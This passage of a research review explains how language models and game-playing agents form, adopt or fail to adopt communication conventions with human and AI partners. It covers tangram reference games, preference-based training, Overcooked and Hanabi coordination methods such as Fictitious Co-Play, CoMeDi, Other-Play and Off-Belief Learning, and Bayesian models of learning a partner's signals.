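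Reasoning may have mattered too. GPT-5.2 used no reasoning in the main basket study. When Zeng's team tried it with low, medium and high reasoning effort, it reached 92 to 100 per cent accuracy in the fourth round. They ran each setting only once or twice, so the evidence is weak, but it supports the same conclusion. The falling accuracy in the original study probably had more to do with how that system was set up than with the ability of AI models to form conventions with each other.

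Even when two copies of a model succeed, their shared wording may have little to do with their history together. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this by building artificial pairs. They matched what a speaker in one real pair said about a tangram with what a speaker in another said about the same tangram at a similar stage. If partners develop their own names, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

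Among humans, the odds that a turn contained a shared phrase were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in pairs of people who had not worked together. For GPT-5, the rate was 98 per cent in both kinds of pair. Where people came up with names like "the batman", GPT-5 described a lime-green, three-pronged crown on a wide, low rectangle, and another copy of GPT-5 that had not worked with the first would write nearly the same description.

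This measure is not well suited to detecting conventions between such wordy speakers, though. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 words or word fragments, so almost any two of them will share some phrase. The sessions were also short, and a pair of models mentioned each tangram less than twice on average. The copies of GPT-5 in the longer tangram experiment must have learned something from each other, since their accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent.

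According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell (2025) tested AI pairs using GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none formed conventions comparable to those of human pairs, whose accuracy rose from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds. GPT-5.5, the most recent model in any of these experiments, played only with copies of itself, so it is unknown how it or its successors would respond to names a person invents.

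### People adopt the model's words

One exchange in the original basket study illustrates how the human director adopted GPT-5.2's wording, while GPT-5.2 did not adopt her shortened description. She first described a basket as a rabbit looking into the camera, and GPT-5.2 asked her to confirm that it had little feet. In the second round she called it the front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and GPT-5.2 asked about the feet again. By the third round she mentioned the feet herself. In the fourth she dropped the red eyes and settled on "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 found the right basket but mentioned the red eyes again in its reply.

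The director adopted her partner's term and shortened her own description, as people do with each other. GPT-5.2 interpreted her descriptions correctly every time, but it kept adding features to the description and never switched to the shorter version.

Some evidence suggests that this imbalance is common. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people solved a puzzle with GPT-4.1, which sometimes gave the instructions and sometimes carried them out. According to the joint basket study's summary of the results, people were more likely to adopt GPT-4.1's names than it was to adopt theirs. GPT-4.1 also failed to revise its assumptions after people corrected it, and it reused shared wording less as the rounds went on.

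If a model keeps repeating its own term and the person is willing to adapt, the pair ends up using the model's term, even if nobody intended that. This may be harmless when both terms are equally good, but the person has given up a name that suited her, and nobody has compared the two.

People don't always adapt to a model's word choices. In *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025), two players wrote down a word at the same time each round and tried to arrive at the same word, without reusing any earlier one. Successful pairs of humans needed 6.4 rounds on average, and people playing with GPT-4o needed 8.4. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word when they played with GPT-4o. Whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI made no detectable difference, which suggests they were reacting to what GPT-4o did.

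Cazalets and colleagues think GPT-4o may have adapted to the person's words more than a human would, so people kept to their own words and let the model adapt. Only 20 people took part, and a game that forbids repetition cannot produce a lasting name. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models always keep to their own words. How readily a model adapts to its partner probably depends on the task and prompt.

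### Why people and models fail to settle on names

Jones and colleagues discuss several reasons why GPT-5 did so much better with a copy of itself than with a person. The simplest is that speaking takes a model no effort. Typing takes people time and effort, so they drop words as soon as they safely can, but GPT-5 had no comparable reason to be brief. It could also look back at its earlier descriptions word for word, so repeating a long one was no harder than repeating a short one.

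In the first experiment, directors generally repeated more of a description if it had led the matcher to the right figure. But when GPT-5 directed a human, it repeated about as much after a failure as after a success, so the person could not rely on hearing a successful name again.

The third possibility is that people and GPT-5 interpret the figures differently. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, and 12 per cent described its geometry. In pairs of GPT-5 copies, 5 per cent were pure comparisons, and almost all the rest were geometric or combined the two.

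The humanlike prompt helps to separate these explanations. It made GPT-5 as brief as a person, raised the share of comparisons to 53 per cent and made it repeat more of a description after a success. Mixed pairs became more accurate, so at least one of these changes probably helped. But a large gap remained even after all three habits looked human, so neither the effort of speaking nor insensitivity to success can fully explain it.

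Differences in how the partners see the figures could account for the rest. A figure that GPT-5 calls a leaping dancer may look to a student like a waiter with a tray. Two copies of GPT-5 are more likely to find the same comparison apt because they learned from the same data. They still needed feedback to get beyond 56 per cent, so their shared training did not give them ready-made names, but it seems to have made it easier for them to agree on some.

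If that is right, two different AI models should also have trouble with each other. In the original basket study, Zeng's team paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, and accuracy fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the partner, accuracy never exceeded 63 per cent. These results come from one or two sessions per pairing, but they resemble the trouble that separately trained Hanabi agents have with one another. Success in self-play, where a model forms conventions with its own copy, is a poor guide to how it will do with anyone else.

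The experiments did not directly measure what either partner saw in a figure, so the explanation rests mostly on ruling out others. The data do not rule out poor vision in the model. A model that has trouble making out a tangram might do well with a copy of itself that makes the same mistakes and badly with a person who doesn't. That model would need better vision, whereas a model that sees the figure clearly but compares it to something different needs to use the partner's name for it instead of its own.

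### Training a model to form conventions

One early remedy was to let the model keep learning during the game. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (2020), Robert Hawkins, Minae Kwon and colleagues had people describe photographs to a model, which had to pick the right one out of four. As the game went on, the model updated its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the person's descriptions. The method used grammar to identify the parts of a description that the person might reuse without the rest. The model adapted to repeated references over the rounds, so it did learn the person's terms, but only as a listener, and the photographs were much easier to tell apart than baskets.

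More recent methods train the model beforehand, so that it forms conventions during a conversation without changing its weights. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples from 2,000 television scripts. They first used software to link all the phrases in a script that refer to the same thing. In one episode of *Frasier*, for example, the main character mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later calls it "the parade".

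They then turned these chains into preference pairs. Each pair contained two possible continuations of the same dialogue, one of which the model should learn to prefer. In about 11,000 pairs, which covered later mentions, the preferred continuation used a short name like "the parade" instead of repeating the full phrase. In another 10,000 or so, which covered first mentions, the preferred continuation used the full phrase. Without this second group, the model might learn to use short names before its partner knows what they mean.

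To help the model keep the two cases apart, Hua and colleagues added a special marker that the model has to write before mentioning something again. It learned to place the marker in a preliminary round of training, which minimised the following quantity:

loss = −(average log-probability of the correct markers) + 20 × (average divergence from the original model on everything else)

The first part shrinks as the model gets better at placing markers correctly. The second grows if the rest of the model's behaviour changes, so the model learns the marker without losing its ability to write. Training on the preference pairs then raised the probability of each preferred continuation and lowered that of the other.

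Hua and colleagues tested the result on a word game with four household items, in which the director has to describe an item, such as a dustpan, without using any part of its name. Each item was the target six times, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the listener. None of the untrained models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, formed conventions, and their messages often got longer. After training, Gemma 2 9B shortened its messages by 26 per cent over the game, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama 3.1 8B shortened its messages by 14 per cent. Both also became more consistent and more accurate as the game went on. Gemma first described a bowl by its colour and its size compared with the other dishes, and ended up calling it "the round thing".

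Human directors shortened their messages to 17 characters, excluding the 35.5 per cent who kept changing their wording, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. An AI partner will sometimes work with people like this, who give it no stable name to adopt.

Both the marker and the penalty for changing other behaviour were necessary. When Hua and colleagues trained the models only to imitate the preferred continuations, the models repeated their first description word for word throughout the game. On a broad test of ability, the full method left Gemma's score almost unchanged and lowered Llama's by 0.8 points out of 100.

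Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did without human dialogue and let models learn from simulated games. The speaker and the listener were both versions of Gemma 3 12B, and each game had four pictures and 20 trials. Each trial went as follows:

1. The speaker sees the pictures, the target and all previous trials, and produces four different descriptions of the target.
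2. The listener, which has seen the same previous trials, guesses a picture for each description.
3. The program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess.
4. It pairs this description with each one that was longer or led to a wrong guess, and marks it as the better of the two.
5. It adds one of the four descriptions, chosen at random, to the history, and the game moves on to the next target.

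Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words, and the listener misunderstands only the shortest. The seven-word description then wins its comparisons with the other three. After several hundred games, the researchers trained the speaker to prefer the winning descriptions.

The listener remembers earlier trials, so a short description is more likely to succeed if it uses words the listener has already connected with the picture. A speaker that needs to be both brief and successful therefore has a reason to reuse those words, even though nothing in this procedure rewards repetition itself.

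Vaduguru's team tested the trained speaker with human listeners in 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Over the photograph games, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and success increased by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, the figures were 29 and 27 per cent. Listeners also chose faster. By the last time they saw a picture, they responded more quickly to this speaker than to the comparison models, so familiarity with the pictures cannot explain all of the gain in speed.

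Versions trained with only half of the signal did not form conventions. A speaker trained only to succeed was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7 per cent over the game. Vaduguru and colleagues trained another speaker only to be brief. When they tested it with GPT-5-mini as the listener, the listener's accuracy on photographs dropped almost to chance. The result for the speaker trained only to succeed fits GPT-5's behaviour in the tangram game, where it had an incentive to be understood but none to be brief.

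### Forming a name and adopting one are different skills

In this experiment, the model was always the speaker and the human was always the listener. The listener could click on the right or wrong picture but could not suggest a name for it. The trained model also gave all the descriptions in Hua and colleagues' word game. Both methods produce a speaker that settles on short terms of its own, but neither experiment tested whether it would give up its term for one that a person had invented.

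A trained model might even be less likely to adopt a human partner's terms. Suppose the model has been successfully calling a tangram "the bunny", and the human then calls it "the kneeling man". The model has learned to prefer the shortest description that works, and "the bunny" is shorter and already works, so the model has no reason to switch.

Hua and colleagues' other test comes a little closer. A model had to continue a real conversation in which a user asks for information from a document. One user asks about the size of "our official registered dealer sign", and a good reply calls it "your sign". Training helped here too, raising the share of cases in which Gemma's wording was at least as concise as the original human reply from 72 to 79 per cent. Shortening the user's own phrase is part of taking up a term, but "sign" is an ordinary word that any stranger would understand. Taking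 up an invented name, such as "martini" for a tangram, requires more of a partner.

Simulated games could train this skill if the partners took turns directing, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment. A listener should more easily understand a name of its own that it has just used, so adopting the partner's name would make short descriptions more likely to succeed. However, the simulated partner would have to see the figures roughly as people do, because practice with a copy of itself would mostly teach the model to adopt names it could have come up with.

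Another approach is for the system to record what the partners have agreed. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a design for a machine matcher that works with a human director and keeps three lists of names: those that are settled, those still under negotiation and those the partners have ruled out. "Martini" would begin on the second list and move to the first once the pair had agreed on it. This record would let the matcher treat a settled name differently from a first attempt and stop requesting confirmation of it. The design covers only how the machine interprets a person's names. To use those names itself, the system would have to check the same record before speaking.

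## How can an agent learn a partner's convention from a few moves?

An AI partner usually has to work out a person's convention from her moves during the game. One approach gives the agent a list of ways its partner might play, which researchers call types. The agent starts with a probability for each type and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the types that predict her moves well.

### Weighing a new meaning against the standard one

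Suppose the agent's list has two meanings for the woman's blue hint. The standard meaning is "play your blue card" and the new one is "discard your oldest card". Before she has given the hint at all, the agent considers the standard meaning nine times as likely. Each time she gives it, the agent compares how probable the hint was under each meaning. If a player with the new meaning in mind would have given it in that position 45 per cent of the time, and a player with the standard meaning 10 per cent of the time, the hint fits the new meaning 4.5 times better. After *n* such hints, the odds on the new meaning are

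odds = (1/9) × 4.5ⁿ

| Blue hints so far | Odds on the new meaning | Probability of the new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 0.91 |

The new meaning becomes the better guess at the second hint, but whether the agent should act on it depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the agent adopts the new meaning too early, it discards its oldest card when its partner was pointing out a blue card to play. The team misses a play and may throw away a card it needs. If the agent adopts the new meaning too late, it plays a blue card that doesn't fit and the team loses a life. She may also stop using the signal after a failure or two.

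If *E* is the harm from acting too early and *L* is the harm from acting too late, the agent should switch when the probability of the new meaning exceeds E/(E + L). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 0.5 and the agent switches at the second hint. If acting too early is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8 and the agent waits for the third hint, by which time the delay may have lost the team two lives. If acting too late is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25, so the agent should try the new meaning at the first hint, even though it is still probably wrong.

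In a real game, an agent that sticks to the standard meaning can learn faster than the table suggests, because a blue card that fails to fit is strong evidence that she didn't mean it to be played. But the agent learns less from two hints in nearly the same position than from two hints in different positions.

### Separating the task from the partner

An agent can easily keep track of two meanings, but the number of possible conventions can grow very quickly. Hanabi has ten hints, one for each colour and number, and each could tell a partner to play or discard any one of his five cards. An agent with a separate type for every possible code would need ten billion types. Shih and colleagues argue that methods that try to model everything about a partner soon become computationally intractable, and they propose learning only what varies between partners.

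Their agent's neural network has a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate partner module for each partner. In state *s*, the task module gives each action *a* a probability g(a|s). It also passes a summary of the state, *z*, to the module for partner *i*, which gives each action a probability of its own, pᵢ(a|z). The agent multiplies the two:

πᵢ(a|s) = g(a|s) × pᵢ(a|z) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1.

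Shih and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the arm-pulling game that has two contexts and four arms. In context A, only arm 1 gives a reward. In context B, arms 2 and 4 give equal rewards, so the players have to settle on one of them. After practice with many partners, the task module should put all its weight on arm 1 in context A and half on each of arms 2 and 4 in context B. With a new partner, the agent then avoids the bad arms from the start. Suppose after some rounds in context B, the new partner's module gives arm 2 a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Multiplying these by the task module's weights gives 0.35 for arm 2, 0.05 for arm 4 and zero for the rest. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give arm 2 a probability of 0.875.

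The multiplication alone doesn't force the modules to divide the work this way. The task module could treat all four arms alike and leave the rest to the partner modules, and then the agent would have to relearn the rules with every new partner. Shih and colleagues prevent this with a penalty during training:

D(s) = Σₐ | g(a|s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s) |

The penalty is zero when the task module's probabilities match the agent's average behaviour across its *n* partners. If half the partners use arm 2 and half use arm 4, the penalty pushes the task module towards a probability of 0.5 for each arm.

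They tested the agent on a larger arm game, a block-placing game and a small version of Hanabi with one colour and two cards per player. In the block game, each player places one block on a two-by-two grid, but only the agent can see the target pattern. Its first move must also show its partner where to place the other block, and partners interpret that move differently. With new partners, the agent trained with the penalty generally did better than a single network shared by all partners, a modular network without the penalty, and a standard method for learning to adapt quickly. It also did better than the modular network without the penalty when familiar partners played a new version of the arm game or the block game.

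This kind of learning takes more than a few moves, though. The agent adapts to a new partner by trial and error, and in the block game and Hanabi it retrains both modules on batches of 160 steps. But the woman might give her blue hint only a handful of times in a whole game.

The design also relies on partners repeating a choice when they see the same options in a new task. Shih and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people, who had five tries at each of three contexts and then moved to a new task together. One context had the same two good arms in both tasks. In the first task, 13 pairs matched on a good arm at their first try, and in the second task 22 did. Of the 22 pairs who had settled on an arm by the end of the first task, 21 chose it again at their first try in the second. In another context, the second task had two different good arms, and only 11 pairs matched at their first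 try, about as many as expected by chance.

An agent can therefore expect a person to carry over a choice when her options are the same. But Shih and colleagues' model also assumes that her choice in one situation gives no information about her choices in others. This assumption is too strict for many improvised codes. If "blue" means the oldest card and "red" the second oldest, an observant partner might guess what "green" means before she uses it.

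### Training with many kinds of partner

An agent should learn a convention faster if it has met similar ones in training. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked, trained a model to imitate them and used the model as a training partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

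1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights. Keep three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
2. Train a new agent to score well with all 96 of these partners, none of which learns any further.

Separate training runs can produce partners with different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen. Because these partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. It also has a memory, so it can use what its partner did earlier in the game.

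In a study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent trained with an imitation of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although their preference for it over the agent trained with an imitation of human play was only just statistically significant.

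Much of this success seems to come from coping with weak partners rather than from reading conventions. The agent averaged 10.6 deliveries with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded play. When Strouse and colleagues left the untrained and half-trained partners out of the agent's training, the average fell to 4.7, even though it had still practised with 32 separately trained partners and whatever conventions they had reached. Leaving out the weaker partners also hurt teams with real people. People spent little of the game moving, and an agent that has practised only with skilled partners has rarely seen a partner stand still.

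Different starting weights don't guarantee different conventions, either. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately produce conventions that fail with one another. Their method, CoMeDi, adds one convention at a time and trains it to maximise

(reward with itself) − α × (reward with the most compatible earlier convention) + β × (mixed-play reward)

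If α = 0.5 and we ignore the last term for now, a convention that earns 5 with itself and 5 with an earlier convention scores 2.5. One that earns 4.5 with itself and 1 with the earlier convention scores 4, so training favours it. Two routes to the same pot don't count as different conventions if people who take different routes can still work together without trouble.

An agent can exploit the first two terms. It can learn to put a plate somewhere odd at the start of the game, see whether its partner responds as a copy of itself would, and stop cooperating if not. It then scores poorly with partners that follow any earlier convention, even though it otherwise plays as they do.

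Mixed-play closes this loophole. A practice game begins with moves drawn at random from the new convention and an earlier one, then switches without notice to ordinary self-play, where the agent scores higher by cooperating. The agent can therefore no longer infer from an odd opening that it has the wrong partner. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game where two players try to meet on a line of five positions, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. When the new convention was paired with the first one, a player stepped off the line in 16 per cent of games without mixed-play and in none with it.

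They then trained a single agent to imitate eight Overcooked conventions while also playing well with itself. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people averaged a score of 3.68 with this agent. They averaged 2.48 with a version trained without mixed-play, 2.24 with an agent whose training partners merely chose different actions from one another, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. A separate group of eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Eight people are too few to establish that the agent is a better partner than a skilled human, but it clearly outscored the other agents.

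The players varied in their conventions. Twenty were closest to the first of the eight conventions, three to the eighth and two to the third, and no player followed any convention perfectly.

However, CoMeDi's final agent has no memory. It can infer which way a person is walking round the kitchen from where she is now, but it cannot remember a routine the two of them established a minute ago. One player complained that it sometimes broke their flow. Such an agent could not learn the blue hint, because the current state of the game doesn't show what "blue" meant last time.

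### Learning from the record of play

In-context reinforcement learning gives the agent that record. A model receives its earlier observations, moves and rewards as input and uses them to choose its next move, while its weights stay fixed. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can adapt to new teammates in a harder version of Overcooked, where players see only the squares around them, recipes change and wrong deliveries lose points.

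Jing and colleagues produced 80 teammates with Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and two related methods. For each teammate, they trained an agent from scratch and recorded its progress from novice to expert. They trained one model, Algorithm Distillation, to predict the next move in these records, hoping it would reproduce the improvement as well as the moves. They trained a second, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict what the fully trained agent would do, given a sample of earlier play. A third learned from the same data to maximise reward directly.

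The test teammates followed hand-written rules instead. For instance, one kind stayed mainly in its own part of the kitchen, and another did a particular job on an assembly line. Each model played 100 games in a row with each teammate, whose policy stayed the same.

| Average score with new teammates | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Model trained to maximise reward | Random moves |
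|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

None of the models did clearly better than random moves, and their scores hardly rose over the 100 games. The averages also overstate what the models contributed, because one kind of teammate could do almost everything alone and earned close to 40 points in most of the familiar kitchens even with a partner that moved at random. In one kitchen with long walking distances, Algorithm Distillation averaged −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9, while random moves scored 0. Jing and colleagues tried longer records, larger models and direct information about the teammate's moves. Some of these changes raised scores a little, but none produced clear learning during play.

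The hand-written teammates differed greatly from those in training and typically chose a different action in more than half of the situations the researchers sampled. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, because with new teammates of the same kind as the training ones, the models scored only moderately better and still barely improved with experience.

These small models were trained only on kitchen data. Larger models trained on text and pictures did learn a pair's tangram names from earlier rounds, so the negative result may not extend to them. Still, giving a model the record of play is evidently not enough to make it learn from that record.

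Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) had more success in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* by giving the agent a small set of responses to choose from. The upper level of their network has a memory and chooses one of six skills, or five in one of the kitchens. The lower level chooses the individual moves that carry out the skill, and another part determines when the upper level chooses again.

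Agents like this often end up with six skills that all do the same thing. To prevent that, Ahmad and colleagues give the lower level a bonus on top of the reward for deliveries:

bonus = KL(moves under the current skill ‖ average moves across all skills)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills and can go left or right. If it goes left 90 per cent of the time with one skill and 10 per cent with the other, the average is 50 per cent and the bonus is about 0.37. If it goes left half the time with both, the bonus is zero. The weight on the bonus falls from 1 to 0.05 during training, so deliveries matter increasingly.

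The bonus makes the skills different from one another but doesn't depend on whether they suit the partner. The upper level has to learn which skills suit a partner from the team's score with 16 training partners. Ahmad and colleagues tested the agent with a human proxy and with 24 people, who also played with HiPT, an earlier agent that chooses among learned skills.

| Average reward by kitchen | Proxy with Fictitious Co-Play | Proxy with the new agent | People with HiPT | People with the new agent |
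|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 119 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 80 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
| Ring | 79 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter circuit | 38 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced coordination | 31 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

When playing with people, the new agent scored 30 to 75 per cent more than HiPT by these figures, although the paper's text puts the gain at 22 to 47 per cent. In separate demonstration sessions, the agent's skills corresponded to different patterns in a person's play. These results are good evidence that the whole design helps, but they don't show how much the bonus contributes, because HiPT also differs in how it decides when to end a skill. People did not play with the Fictitious Co-Play agent in this study.

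### When the convention is not on the list

All of these methods work best when the person's convention resembles something the agent has met or can represent. With an explicit list of types, this is because a meaning that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however well it fits.

Suppose the woman's blue hint means "discard the card that no hint has touched", but the agent considers only "play your blue card" and "discard your oldest card". Each hint that fits both discard rules then makes the agent more confident that she means "discard your oldest card", which is wrong.

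A longer list makes this less likely but slows learning. Suppose the list has ten new meanings (playing or discarding the card in each of five positions) and the agent divides its initial 10 per cent for new meanings equally among them, so the right one starts at 1 per cent. If it again fits each hint 4.5 times better than every alternative, its probability rises to 4 per cent after one hint, 17 per cent after two, 48 per cent after three and 81 per cent after four. Even this list leaves out "the untouched card", which can be in any position.

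The agent can also reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose this option starts at 5 per cent, and that under it each of ten legal hints has a 10 per cent chance. If each hint she chose had only a 2 per cent chance under every listed meaning, each one multiplies the odds of "none of these" by five. Its probability reaches 0.57 after two hints and 0.87 after three. The agent still doesn't know what she means, but it has good reason to stop acting on any of the listed meanings.

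Trained agents can fail in a similar way, even though they have no explicit list. In the cramped kitchen, Sarkar and colleagues found that some agents picked up an onion and expected the human to fetch a plate. If she didn't, they stood holding the onion, because none of their training conventions had led to that situation.

The same researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the agent's eight conventions best matched what it saw during games with people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the classifier gave one convention a probability above 50 per cent for only 2,349 of 5,000 observations. The rest did not necessarily show new conventions, since carrying an onion to an empty pot, for example, would fit several of the eight equally well. Either way, the agent often had to act without a clear match.

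Adding more training partners of the same kind brings diminishing gains. When Strouse and colleagues increased the number of separately trained partners from 4 to 32, deliveries with the human proxy rose from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 partners raised them only to 10.8. They warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large set of partners to cover enough strategies.

Recordings of people can fill some of the gaps. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that generates training partners. Developers can train it on simulated agents, then adjust it with a small amount of human data. But models of people can also miss some human behavior. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares the paths that people and imitation models took through three Overcooked kitchens, and finds that people took some paths the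 models did not.

Overcooked is also an easy test because the kitchen limits the possible conventions. There are only two ways round a ring-shaped kitchen, so a small set of training partners can include both, but an arbitrary signal could mean almost anything. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-play can fail when agents can signal without penalty, since they can then check at every step whether they have the right partner. They suggest removing such signals or penalizing them, but a designer can do that only in a simulator, and a person can still invent her own signal.

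## When is it better to keep to a standard convention?

Learning a person's convention takes several rounds, and an agent may misread the person while it learns. It can avoid both problems by playing in a way that a new partner already understands. Some standard conventions come from a community that teaches them. Others need no teaching because one way of playing stands out enough that strangers choose it independently.

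### Playing what a stranger would choose

Hu and colleagues introduce their training method, Other-Play, with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two strangers who each choose at random among the nine score 0.11 points on average, so they do better to pull the tenth.

The odd lever can be the better choice even if the agent isn't sure that the stranger will reason this way. If she pulls it with probability *q*, choosing it is worth 0.9*q*, while each of the other nine levers is worth (1 − *q*)/9. The odd lever is better when *q* exceeds 11 per cent.

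Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. The agent then learns the policy π that maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here J is the team's expected score and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels shuffled. In the lever game, shuffling mixes up the nine equal levers but leaves the odd one where it is, so partners can reliably match only by choosing the odd lever.

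Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so during training each copy of the agent sees them in its own random order. Because a card that is blue to one copy may be red to the other, the copies can't agree that a "blue" hint means "discard your oldest card".

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of several methods. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 24.0 points with copies of themselves but 2.5 in cross-play, where separately trained agents are paired. Other-Play raised the cross-play average to 15.3. Adding a training task, predicting whether each card was playable, raised the cross-play average to 17.7 for self-play and 22.1 for Other-Play.

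The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Counting points from those games, they averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Shuffling the colours can't remove a convention that treats every colour alike. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which a stranger could not have guessed. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which two players each choose one of two levers in two rounds and lose a point whenever their choices differ. After a match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choices or both switching.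 Other-Play rates the two plans equally, but an agent that repeats won't match one that switches.

Most people would probably repeat the choice that just worked, because it stands out, as it did for the pairs in Shih and colleagues' arm-pulling experiment. A game's symmetries don't capture this preference.

### Reading past moves literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) starts from what a move literally reveals. If a partner in a card game hints that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green. If the pair hints colours only for playable cards, the hint also means that the card is playable, but an agent can't assume that a stranger follows this convention.

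An Off-Belief agent makes different assumptions about the past and the future. It interprets past moves as though a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, and it expects everyone to follow π₁, the policy it is learning, from now on. Suppose *h* is what a player has seen so far and τ is a full account of the game that fits it, including the hidden cards. The player values its position as

V(h) = Σ P(τ | h, π₀) × (expected score from τ if everyone follows π₁)

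The sum covers every τ that fits *h*. Training can then repeat the procedure, using the policy from one level as π₀ for the next:

- **Level 1.** π₀ chooses legal moves at random. A random player would hint "green" whether or not the card was playable, so the agent learns only that the card is green. The agent still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts they reveal.
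- **Level 2.** The agent interprets past moves as though a level 1 player had made them. That player shares useful facts, so a hinted card is probably important. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, she may know something against it.
- **Levels 3 and 4.** Each level interprets moves as though the level below had made them, which adds another step of inference.

Hu's team proves that a given π₀ leads to a single π₁, so agents trained separately should end up with the same policy, apart from training errors. The proof covers turn-based games. In the lever game both players move at once, so there is no past move to interpret and the method works just like self-play.

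A small game shows why the agent needs both assumptions. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Self-play agents used the light, and when researchers paired agents from separate runs, about half of the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10. Level 1 Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner. Agents that assumed random play in the future as well as the past ended the game, because they could not assume Bob would guess correctly even if he saw the pet.

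If a share *p* of partners read the light as Alice intends, using it earns 20*p* − 10 points on average, which beats removing the barrier only when *p* exceeds 75 per cent. Repeated play makes the arbitrary signal more attractive. If the partners see each result and only one of them reverses the code after a failure, the light earns nothing on average in the first round and 10 points in every later one, so its total overtakes the barrier's in the third round. But if both partners reverse the code, they fail again.

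In two-player Hanabi, the Off-Belief agents scored as follows. The human proxy imitated games from an online platform.

| Agent | With its own copy | In cross-play | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 16.5 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

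Literal play scores almost 21 points, about three fewer than the best agents in the table. Level 2 adds the modest assumption that partners tend to share useful facts, which raises the score with the human proxy by about 2.5 points. Levels 3 and 4 together add less than one point.

### What these agents miss

Neither method would teach an agent that the woman's blue hint means "discard your oldest card". A level 1 Off-Belief agent would learn which of its cards are blue, and a higher-level agent would also infer that those cards matter, but neither would learn her meaning from repeated hints. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people can introduce conventions during a game and that handling this will take fundamentally new methods.

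*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) objects that even when one option stands out, people don't always choose it. They often settle on a convention because of their circumstances or their past dealings with each other. The tangram experiments support this, since each pair kept names that had happened to work for them. The objection is stronger once two partners have some history than at their first meeting.

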